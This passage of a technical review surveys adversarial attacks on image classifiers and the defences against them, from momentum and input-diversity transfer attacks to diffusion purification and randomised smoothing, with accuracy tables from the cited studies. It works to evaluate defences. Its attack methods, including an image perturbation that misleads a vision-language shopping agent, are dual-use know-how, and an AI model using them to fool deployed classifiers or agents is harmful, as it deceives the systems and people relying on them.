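The clip function keeps every value of δ between −ε and ε. Each pass through the data takes about as much computation as two passes of ordinary training, because every image needs one extra gradient.

This is close to the R+FGSM training that left an MNIST network 18.0% accurate under PGD in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues. R+FGSM divides the budget between a random step of fixed size and a gradient step. The newer version can start anywhere within the budget, and its gradient step can be longer because it clips the result afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues had therefore come close to a workable single-step method in the original paper on ensemble adversarial training, but they turned to examples from other models instead.

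*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start does not prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets. At a budget of 16/255, a network trained with the random start was 22.24% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 30.65% for one trained on 10-step PGD.

The same paper attributes the benefit of the random start to a shorter perturbation, whereas Tramèr and colleagues thought that the random start moved the attack away from misleading curvature near the image. FGSM always uses the full budget at every pixel, so with d pixel values its perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε·√d. A random start followed by a clipped step produces a shorter perturbation on average, and the upper bound on its expected length ranges from ε·√(d/3) to ε·√d depending on the step size. The gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter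 distance, so the single step better approximates the worst case. At a large enough budget, even the shortened step is too long for the gradient to predict the loss well.

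## Stronger transfer attacks (2017 to 2026)

By 2018, attackers who knew the whole system could defeat both ensemble adversarial training and HGD. The remaining claim was that both defences resist attackers who don't have the model's weights and don't query it. This claim rested partly on the observation by Kurakin et al. and Tramèr et al. that multi-step attacks transfer poorly between models.

The observation was correct for the attacks of the time. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, repeated it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every tested network classified correctly, at a budget of 16/255. When the examples were computed on an ordinary Inception v3, Inception v4 correctly classified 71.8% of those made with FGSM and 77.2% of those made with ten-step I-FGSM, although I-FGSM fooled the source model every time. Fewer and fewer examples transferred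 as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Plain I-FGSM still transferred poorly in the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues.

It was a mistake to treat poor transfer as a property of all multi-step attacks. Dong and colleagues attributed it to overfitting. Different networks draw similar boundaries between classes around an image, but each also has small irregular regions where it alone goes wrong. I-FGSM always follows the latest gradient, so its adversarial examples easily end up in one of these regions. Dong and colleagues compared computing an adversarial example to training a network, with the source models as the training data. Fooling a new model then corresponds to generalising to new data, so attackers can use existing machine learning remedies for overfitting.

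### Momentum and several source models

One such remedy is momentum, which trainers use to steady the path of gradient descent. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of absolute values, gives every step's gradient the same weight. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and the attack transferred best with μ around 1, where old gradients keep their full weight. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, ending where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value moves up at every step.

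Adding momentum to the attack reduced Inception v4's accuracy in the test above from 77.2% to 51.2%. It had little effect on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, which was still 92.2% accurate.

Using several source models is like adding training data. Dong and colleagues attacked the average of the models' logits, which worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. An ordinary Inception v3 was 62.2% to 73.3% accurate on I-FGSM examples made with one other network, but 27.9% accurate on examples made with three networks together. Adding momentum lowered this to 12.1%. FGSM on the same three networks left Inception v3 54.3% accurate, so with enough source models, a multi-step attack transferred far better than a single-step one, even without momentum.

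The ensemble-trained networks resisted longer. Attacks that used momentum and six source models left them with 59.7% to 76.7% accuracy. Dong and colleagues said they were the first to show that these networks were vulnerable to black-box attacks.

### Random changes to the input

People who train image classifiers often crop or resize the training images at random to prevent overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied this to attacks. At each step, the attack resizes and pads the image at random with probability p, and otherwise leaves it alone. It then computes the gradient through whichever version it has:

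xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(T(xₜ; p)), y)))

T is the random change, which is nearly the same operation that Xie had used as a defence a year earlier. Adversarial examples that fail after a small shift were of little use against that defence, and they also tend to fail on a different network. The white-box attack on random layers by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averages over several random versions at each step, but this attack doesn't.

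Xie and colleagues computed attacks on six networks and tested them on a seventh. They used a perturbation budget of 15/255 and only images that all seven networks classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy of each ensemble-trained network when it was the network being tested, converted from the attacks' success rates.

| Attack on the six other networks | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
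|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 87.1% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 77.2% | 73.9% | 84.2% |
| I-FGSM with random input changes | 63.7% | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| I-FGSM with both | 55.4% | 55.5% | 60.6% |

In these tests, random input changes strengthened the attack more than momentum did. The six source models always included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had access to models closely related to the target. Tramèr and colleagues' rules for a black-box attacker allow this, though they had not tested an attacker with such closely related models.

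The same paper rebuilt the leading defences of the 2017 competition and attacked them under its rules, with budgets of 4 to 16. The attack used eight source models, including the released ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. That model kept only 7.6% accuracy, but this is a white-box result and can't be compared with the others. The winning system of Liao and colleagues, with its four HGDs, was 85.1% accurate under the momentum attack and 80.0% when Xie and colleagues added random input changes. The same addition lowered the accuracy of their own second-placed entry from 54.3% to 30.2%. The random changes closely match the random layers in that entry, so the attack was close to adaptive in this case.

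HGD still looked strong at that point, even though the attack's source models included public networks like those inside the winning system.

### Averaging over shifted images

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from the observation that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. An attack fitted closely to the regions that matter to its source model may miss those that matter to the target. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

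max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of Σ wᵢⱼ · L(f(Tᵢⱼ(x′)), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weight wᵢⱼ is smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would seem to require 225 gradients per step.

One gradient is enough, because a convolutional network responds in much the same way to an object that moves by a few pixels. The gradient at a shifted copy is therefore roughly the gradient at the original. The sum over all copies becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient with a kernel W:

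xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The blur makes the perturbation smoother, which probably matters as much against denoisers as the difference in regions does. In the earlier example, a linear classifier gives neighbouring pixel values the weights 3 and −1, and a denoiser that averages each pair cancels FGSM completely. If these weights alternate along a whole row, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns them all into 1. The attacker then lowers both values in each pair, and the score falls by 2ε per pair with or without the denoiser. This is half the damage that FGSM does to the undefended classifier, but the attack works even if the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser.

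The blur similarly weakens attacks on real networks when the target is the source model. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested single-step FGSM on its source model, a ResNet-152. The model's accuracy was 28.5% under the attack without the blur and 50.7% with it.

### Both defences under the same attack

Dong and colleagues ran their attack on both kinds of defence. They used four ordinary networks as source models, a budget of 16/255 and the 1,000 public images from the 2017 competition. The attacker had no defended network at all, and took no account of any defence when computing the gradients. Converted from error rates, the accuracies were:

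| Defence | FGSM | Momentum | Random input changes | Random input changes and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, three sources | 72.5% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 15.2% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, four sources | 76.3% | 51.7% | 36.7% | 17.3% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 86.6% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 22.0% |
| HGD (competition winner) | 95.1% | 61.4% | 42.3% | 17.4% |
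| Random resizing and padding (second place) | 86.2% | 67.2% | 48.3% | 18.6% |
| Anil Thomas's entry (third place) | 80.2% | 56.1% | 36.3% | 16.9% |
| JPEG compression | 61.9% | 32.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| Total-variance minimisation | 70.0% | 49.9% | 35.9% | 20.2% |

HGD lost the most accuracy between the weakest attack and the strongest, falling by 77.7 points compared with 57.3 to 64.6 points for the ensemble-trained networks. It was 8.5 points more accurate than the best of them under FGSM but 4.6 points less accurate under the strongest attack. HGD's lead had also almost disappeared under the strongest transfer attack in Liao and colleagues' own tests.

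Under the strongest attack, though, the two families did equally badly. The three ensemble-trained networks averaged 18.2% and the five other defences 17.9%. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of just over one point, so only the largest differences in the last column are meaningful.

The families also overlap, because the top competition entries contain ensemble-trained networks. The second-placed entry puts random layers in front of the same Inception ResNet v2 that appears in the third row, and the layers brought no benefit under any of the four attacks. They added about 15 points in the competition, but many attackers there had the network's weights. Random layers seem to help by disrupting perturbations fitted to the exact network, whereas transferred perturbations are fitted to a different one.

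JPEG compression had already dropped to 17.5% before the blur, which lowered it by less than a point. The blur lowered every other defence by 16 to 32 points.

The attacker had some indirect help, because Dong and colleagues tested kernels of different widths against five of the eight defences and chose one at which the success rate had levelled off. Someone attacking an unknown system couldn't do this, but the exact choice probably made little difference, since wider kernels worked about equally well.

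HGD's 42.3% under random input changes differs from the 80.0% that Xie and colleagues measured a year earlier with a similar attack, partly because the budget was always 16 here but as low as 4 under the competition's rules. The source models, images and settings also differed.

### Gradients through skip connections

All these improvements treat the source model as a single block. Wu and colleagues looked inside it. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

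zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The part that passes zᵢ on unchanged is the skip connection, and fᵢ₊₁ is the residual module. On the way back to the image, the gradient picks up a factor of 1 + ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ at each block, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The attack simply shrinks the other term:

1 + γ · ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ, with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose a network has three blocks and each residual module contributes 0.8. The full factor is 1.8³ ≈ 5.83, and the path that uses only skip connections contributes 1, or 17% of it. With γ = 0.5, each residual module contributes 0.4, so the full factor falls to 1.4³ ≈ 2.74 and the skip-only path accounts for 36%. Scaling by γ requires no extra computation and works with any gradient-based attack.

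Wu and colleagues think that skip connections carry low-level information that different networks share. Ten-step PGD computed on a DenseNet-201, which has very many skip connections, left an ordinary Inception v3 with 64.0% accuracy. Setting γ = 0.5 lowered this to 34.5%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) develops the idea further.

Against ensemble-trained networks, the skip-connection attack did less damage than the blur, but the two worked well together. Wu and colleagues computed attacks on three ordinary networks, none with an Inception architecture. They describe the targets as ensembles of three or four networks, which is an easy mistake to make given the method's name. The table gives accuracies at 16/255, converted from success rates.

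| Attack on three ordinary networks | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.4% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| Skip connections | 33.9% | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| Blur | 25.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Skip connections and blur | 12.4% | 14.9% | 22.3% |

### The 2020 revision

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues revised the paper that had introduced ensemble adversarial training. They now state in the abstract that later work found more elaborate black-box attacks, which transfer much better and reduce the accuracy of their models. In a new section, they call the attack of Wu and colleagues the best to date and report that it reduces the accuracy of their own most robust ImageNet model to 22%. The same network had scored 73.0% in 2017 under the worst of 20 transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 22.0% in 2019,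 on different images.

None of this contradicts the paper's generalisation bound, which covers only future attacks that are not "much stronger" than those used in training.

Tramèr and colleagues maintain that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to the new attacks. Wu and colleagues' results support this, but the benefit is small. Under the most damaging attack they report for each network, an ordinary Inception v3 was 6.9% accurate, and the ensemble-trained versions were 12.4% and 14.9% accurate. An ordinary Inception ResNet v2 was 11.7% accurate, and the ensemble-trained version was 22.3% accurate. In 2017, the method had raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points for both architectures.

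Under the blur alone, the ensemble-trained networks did worse than ordinary ones. The ordinary Inception ResNet v2 was 43.2% accurate and the ensemble-trained one 33.8%, and Inception v3 showed a similar reversal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attack took 20 steps against the ensemble-trained networks and 10 against the others. The training examples also all came from an unblurred single-step attack, which may have left the networks more exposed to smooth perturbations.

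In the revision, Tramèr and colleagues also concede that adversarial training with multi-step attacks has superseded their method. They call multi-step adversarial training the state of the art in both the white-box setting and the black-box setting, for which they designed their own method.

### Attackers who send queries

An attacker who can try images out on the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested ensemble adversarial training and input transformations against both kinds of black-box attacker, as well as against white-box attacks adapted to each defence. On ImageNet they used 1,000 photographs and eight models:

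- an ordinary Inception v3
- the same ordinary network behind JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, random resizing and padding, or RandMix, another randomised defence
- an ensemble-trained Inception v3
- a network trained with adversarial logit pairing
- the PGD-trained ResNet-152 with denoising blocks

HGD was not among them.

Some query attacks, such as NES, use the system's scores. NES works much like SPSA. With 100 random directions per step, it needs 200 queries per step, so the benchmark's limit of 20,000 queries allows 100 steps. Other attacks use only the winning label. They start from an image that the system already gets wrong, such as random noise, and search along the boundary between right and wrong answers for a point closer to the original image. Returning only labels makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

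The best defence on ImageNet depended on the type of attack. The PGD-trained network with denoising blocks did best under white-box attacks. Under query attacks, RandMix and random resizing with padding had the highest accuracy in most cases, ahead of ensemble adversarial training. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did somewhat better than no defence. For transfer attacks, Dong and colleagues report mainly that momentum and random input changes lowered accuracy more than FGSM and I-FGSM did. They published the ImageNet results only as curves.

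The reported CIFAR-10 figures suggest how far to trust the success of randomised defences. The next table shows accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. N-Attack also uses the model's output scores, but it searches for a distribution of perturbations that tend to fool the model instead of estimating a gradient.

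| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | White-box I-FGSM | Transferred I-FGSM | NES queries | N-Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |

Most of the random self-ensemble's apparent robustness to NES was a failure of the attack. The defence looks like the best by a wide margin under NES, but N-Attack lowered its accuracy by 31 points and the white-box attack lowered it by 56. Suppose a small change to the image alters the loss by 0.002, while the defence's randomness shifts it by about 0.1 at every query. The attacker would need to average about 5,000 pairs of queries to make the noise as small as the signal, and that would reveal the effect of changing the image in only one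 direction.

Against defences without randomness, attacks using only queries were about as effective as attacks using the weights. N-Attack left the PGD-trained network 48.6% accurate, compared with 48.3% for the white-box attack. On the network behind JPEG compression, it lowered accuracy slightly more than the white-box attack, which had to approximate the gradient. Accuracy under transfer attacks is much higher for both defences, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker with 20,000 queries could do.

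Ensemble-trained networks and HGD are also deterministic. Both were close to 0% accurate under white-box multi-step attacks, so an attacker without the weights but with enough queries could probably lower their accuracy almost as far. Keeping the weights private protects them only if the owner also limits queries.

Dong and colleagues warn against ranking defences at a single budget. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network beat another under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. They recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets and numbers of steps. A follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), plots it over a range of budgets. It uses VMI-FGSM, a later version of the momentum attack, for its black-box tests. Most published comparisons between ensemble adversarial training and HGD use only a budget of 16.

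### Training against public models again

*PubDef* (2023) revived the idea of training on other models' adversarial examples, with a narrower aim. It considers attackers who download public models for the same task, compute adversarial examples on them and submit these to a private target. The attackers may submit several images but can't run a query attack, either because a failed attempt gives them away, as it might in a login system, or because the owner has other protection against queries. Such attacks need few resources and little skill. Many attackers in the 2017 competition used much the same approach.

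The defender can download the same models. *PubDef* describes each transfer attack as a pair (S, A), where S is a public source model and A is an attack method, so 20 models and 5 methods would give 100 pairs. The ensemble adversarial training of 2017 used two or three fixed models and one method, Step-LL, for its transferred examples. The attacks that later defeated it came from other models and used momentum, random input changes or blurred gradients.

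The paper reports that its defence also generalises very well to public models that the defender didn't know about. But its assumptions exclude a case that Tramèr and colleagues had allowed for, in which the attacker learns how the defender trained the network and trains a private copy to attack. Because the copy isn't a public model, good results against public models don't show how well the defence would work in this case.

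## Diffusion denoisers and current adversarial training (2022 to 2026)

Input denoising returned in 2022 as purification with diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nie and colleagues called their version DiffPure, and Carlini and colleagues introduced much the same idea at about the same time. Unlike HGD, which had to train on adversarial images and the responses of one classifier, a diffusion model trains only on clean pictures with random noise added. It therefore can't overfit to particular attacks, and anyone can put a ready-made one in front of their classifier.

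### Purification step by step

At the core of a diffusion model is a denoiser D. Training takes a clean image x, adds Gaussian noise of a random strength t, and reduces the squared distance between the denoiser's guess and the clean image:

E ‖D(x + t·z; t) − x‖²

Here z contains an independent standard normal random number for each pixel value. Purification then works as follows, in the version that Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, build on:

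1. Take the input x′, which may or may not be adversarial, and add noise up to a chosen level σ, which gives x′ + σ·z.
2. Let the denoiser guess the clean image, and move the noisy image part of the way towards this guess. To get from noise level t to a lower level s, the new image is xₛ = xₜ + ((t − s)/t) · (D(xₜ; t) − xₜ).
3. Repeat step 2 until almost no noise is left.
4. Classify the result.

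Going from noise level 10 to level 8, for example, moves the image a fifth of the way toward the denoiser's current guess at the clean image. The first guesses are blurry, because many different images could have produced such a noisy one, and they sharpen as the noise falls. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. Because the random noise is new on every run, purifying the same image twice gives different results, which the classifier may label differently.

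### Choosing the noise level

The noise has to drown the perturbation without drowning the object. The linear classifier from earlier shows how hard this is. With n pixel values and weights of equal size m, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n, while Gaussian noise typically moves it by σ·m·√n. The attack's effect is therefore larger by a factor of

ε·√n / σ

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At the usual budget of 8/255, the factor falls to 1 only when σ reaches 1.74, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would obscure the image. At any usable noise level, the perturbation remains, so purification works only if the denoiser removes it along with the noise. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified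 image still belongs to the original class.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, had to pick the right product from five on a web-shop page. An oblivious attacker changed the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. The noise level is given as a fraction of the diffusion model's full range, which ends in pure noise.

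| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The loss on clean pages more than doubled between levels 0.3 and 0.4, without any gain under attack. The last column covers only 60 pages, so small differences there mean little. *DiffAttack* (2023) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack at 8/255. More noise lowered clean accuracy, and a moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack, partly because a short purification process makes the attacker's gradient easier to compute.

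Nguyen and colleagues show that, with the kind of diffusion model DiffPure uses, a photo of a panda holding a bamboo stick loses the detail of the stick at a noise level of 4 (in their paper's units), and the panda is unrecognisable at 16. Their own defence, NADD, uses a lot of noise but pulls the image back towards the input during the first part of the reverse process. The target is a random point some distance from the input, because the input may contain the perturbation. When they continued the pull until the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier reconstructed the perturbation too.

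### How DiffPure's robustness shrank

DiffPure reported strong results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 behind the purifier was 89.0% accurate on clean images and 70.6% accurate under attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures for a ResNet-50 were 67.8% and 40.9%. Unlike the first tests of HGD, which were oblivious, Nie and colleagues' tests attacked the purifier and classifier together, using APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. However, their attack did not have the exact gradient.

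Backpropagating through a diffusion purifier was difficult because it took too much memory. HGD cleans an image in one pass, so backpropagation through it is routine. A diffusion purifier may run its denoiser 100 times, and ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every run in memory. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) could not fit more than 150 steps of a related purifier on their GPU. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but only approximates the gradient. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that evaluating a purifier this way overstates its robustness. They computed the attack through a shortened reverse process with fewer, longer steps.

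Du and colleagues compute the exact gradient with checkpointing. The attack stores only the image and the random numbers at each step, and recomputes the rest when backpropagation reaches that step. GPU memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long.

The next table shows how much the gradient matters. Every row is for a DiffPure-style purifier in front of a WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first and last rows come from Du and colleagues, and the third is a figure Nguyen and colleagues list for PGD.

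| How the attacker gets the gradient | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the purifier leaves the image unchanged | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method (DiffPure's published result) | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim's protocol | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| Exact gradient | 93.3% | 42.8% |

The defence is nearly the same in all four rows, although the test images and the number of purifications per image differ. The approximation in the first row defeated JPEG compression and rounding in 2018 but fails here, presumably because a diffusion purifier changes the image too much. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists almost the same accuracy, 42.2%, for DiffPure attacked with exact gradients, using a larger classifier that was 92.5% accurate on clean images.

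On ImageNet at 4/255, attacking with the exact gradient lowered accuracy from the published 40.9% to 22% with a ResNet-50, and from 44.4% to 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. Clean accuracy was 77% and 81%, respectively. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, and undefended classifiers got 90% of them right, so the images were fairly easy. Accuracy would probably be lower on typical photographs.

A purifier based on an energy-based model, which cleans the image in 1,500 small steps, did much worse. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 49.8% when the attack used the approximate gradient to 6.1% when it used the exact one. Its clean accuracy was 84.5%.

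### Why randomness makes the tests unreliable

As with the random transformations of 2017, the attacker has to average the gradient over many random runs at every step. Du and colleagues use 20. With 100 attack steps and 100 denoising steps, the denoiser runs 200,000 times for a single image, not counting the backward pass. They report that attacks on the slower purifiers can take several days, which gives evaluators an obvious reason to use fewer runs or steps. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient, and used the full gradient with many more purifications and attack steps.

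Measured accuracy also depends partly on chance. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. When they purified each attacked image once, accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications, it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. Averaging also changes the defence, because it amplifies the more common answer. If an image is classified correctly in 60% of purifications, a majority vote over 51 of them is right about 93% of the time, but if it is classified correctly in only 40%, the vote is rarely right.

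Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. *DiffAttack* reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues reran that attack, averaged over 50 purifications, and got 61.6%. They warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong in one random run.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that purifiers are robust mainly because they are random. It tests them against an attacker who also knows the random numbers, and concludes that they mostly hide the effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. This would explain why the accuracy of HGD, which contains no randomness, fell to 0%. The finding is not necessarily an objection to purification, since a defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, but the denoiser then mainly repairs damage done by the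 defender's own noise.

The paper adds adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training as a remedy. This may well help, but it gives up the advantage of a denoiser trained without adversarial examples.

### Smooth perturbations and attacks from other purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise, which is mostly fine-grained. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues, therefore makes smooth, low-frequency changes that look more like natural image content. It limits them with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a maximum change per pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, one of them a version of DiffPure, to 0.0%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42.8% because the attacker's limit is different, but it shows that the remaining robustness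 depends on the kind of perturbation. The purifier proposed in *TARO* remained substantially more robust under this attack.

Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks through one public diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including DiffPure, JPEG compression and a mean filter. With perturbations of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average on images that every system had classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2017 that an attacker could practise on a copy of a defence, and in this study a purifier of the same general type was enough. However, every purifier was paired with the same classifier, and the attacker had its weights. An owner who also keeps the classifier private would be better protected.

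### The one guarantee

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds. Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image that Salman and colleagues combined with a trained denoiser, gives a lower bound. If the noise has strength σ and a single noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

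The formula comes from assuming a flat boundary between two classes. If noise leaves the image on the right side with probability p, the image lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary is worse, so the guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who knows the whole system.

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which makes p small, and this is where the denoiser comes in. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model for it. (Tramèr, of ensemble adversarial training, was one of the co-authors.)

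The 33% provable accuracy that Salman and colleagues reached on ImageNet applies to perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, which is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by about 0.33/255. Changing every value by the full 4/255 gives a length of 6.1, about twelve times as much.

Adding more noise doesn't solve this. If the system gives 100,000 noisy copies the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 3.81σ. An R of 6.1 would require σ = 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The guarantee holds, but in practice this method can't extend it to the maximum-norm budgets used in the comparisons of ensemble adversarial training and HGD.

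### Which family is ahead

Adversarial training has also improved, partly because several of the best recent methods use diffusion models to generate extra training images. Dou and colleagues compare against a 2023 network that was trained with a million additional images.

The next table compares the two families on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, always with a WideResNet-28-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for comparing defences. PGD used 200 steps and, for random defences, averaged over 20 purifications. The first, third and fourth rows are from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others are from Dou and colleagues.

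| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (best of three networks) | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training (2023) | 91.1% | – | 63.4% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| RAMRM-Pure | 93.1% | 62.1% | 75.8% |

Every purifier in the table beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, but adversarial training wins under PGD. Dou and colleagues note that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models because the models' gradients are obfuscated, yet they use it for their comparison with adversarial training. The attacker can choose the attack, so each defence should be judged by the lower figure in its row. By that standard, adversarial training has 63.4%, RAMRM-Pure 62.1% and NADD 59.5%.

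The gap between RAMRM-Pure and adversarial training is too small to matter, because tests on 512 images have a standard error of about two points. RAMRM-Pure is also slightly more accurate on clean images. But its designers tested it themselves, and DiffPure scored 28 points lower when other people tested it. The gap is wider with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained network was 92.2% accurate on clean images and 66.6% under the stronger of the two attacks, compared with 90.7% and 60.0% for NADD.

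RAMRM-Pure hides parts of the image, uses a diffusion-based model to fill them in, and adjusts the image until the reconstruction fits. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned this model with a classification loss, much as Liao and colleagues had trained the label-guided HGD. Without fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD was only 50.6%.

Purification does better when the perturbation limit is Euclidean. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, NADD was 93.3% accurate on clean images and 81.0% under the stronger attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same size in that comparison was trained for Euclidean perturbations and scored 91.8% and 78.8%. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in purifiers not needing training for a particular norm, although the best settings for NADD differed between the two norms.

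The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record 44.2% accuracy for NADD under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 76.2% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network they list scored 39.1% under attack and 63.9% on clean images. There are two reasons to doubt the record. AutoAttack overestimated NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points, and a similar gap on ImageNet would put NADD below adversarial training. The comparison also covers only four adversarially trained networks, one of them from Wong and co-authors, who published their fast single-step method in 2020. Newer ones exist, such as the 2025 ConvNeXt-B that Wang and colleagues test. NADD's advantage of about 12 points in clean accuracy is much less doubtful.

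### What each defence costs

Purification requires hardly any training if a suitable diffusion model is available to download. Adversarial training requires a separate run for every new classifier, and the run for Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

The main practical drawback of purification is its running time. On an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier, which purifies each image eight times. NADD needs 29 denoising steps and takes 1.1 seconds, twice as long as the winning system of 2017 took on much older hardware. Averaging over several purifications multiplies the time. In Dou and colleagues' tests, the more accurate RAMRM-Pure took more than twice as long as DiffPure on CIFAR-10 but was somewhat faster on ImageNet.

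Diffusion denoisers may work with far fewer steps. *ADBM* reports results for DDIM, a way of running the reverse process that normally adds no fresh noise. Clean accuracy was 93.5% with 100 steps and 91.8% with one, while accuracy under attack was 41.2% and 41.4%. The older DDPM procedure, which adds noise at every step, reached 45.8% under attack with 100 steps, but its clean accuracy fell to 17.6% with one step.

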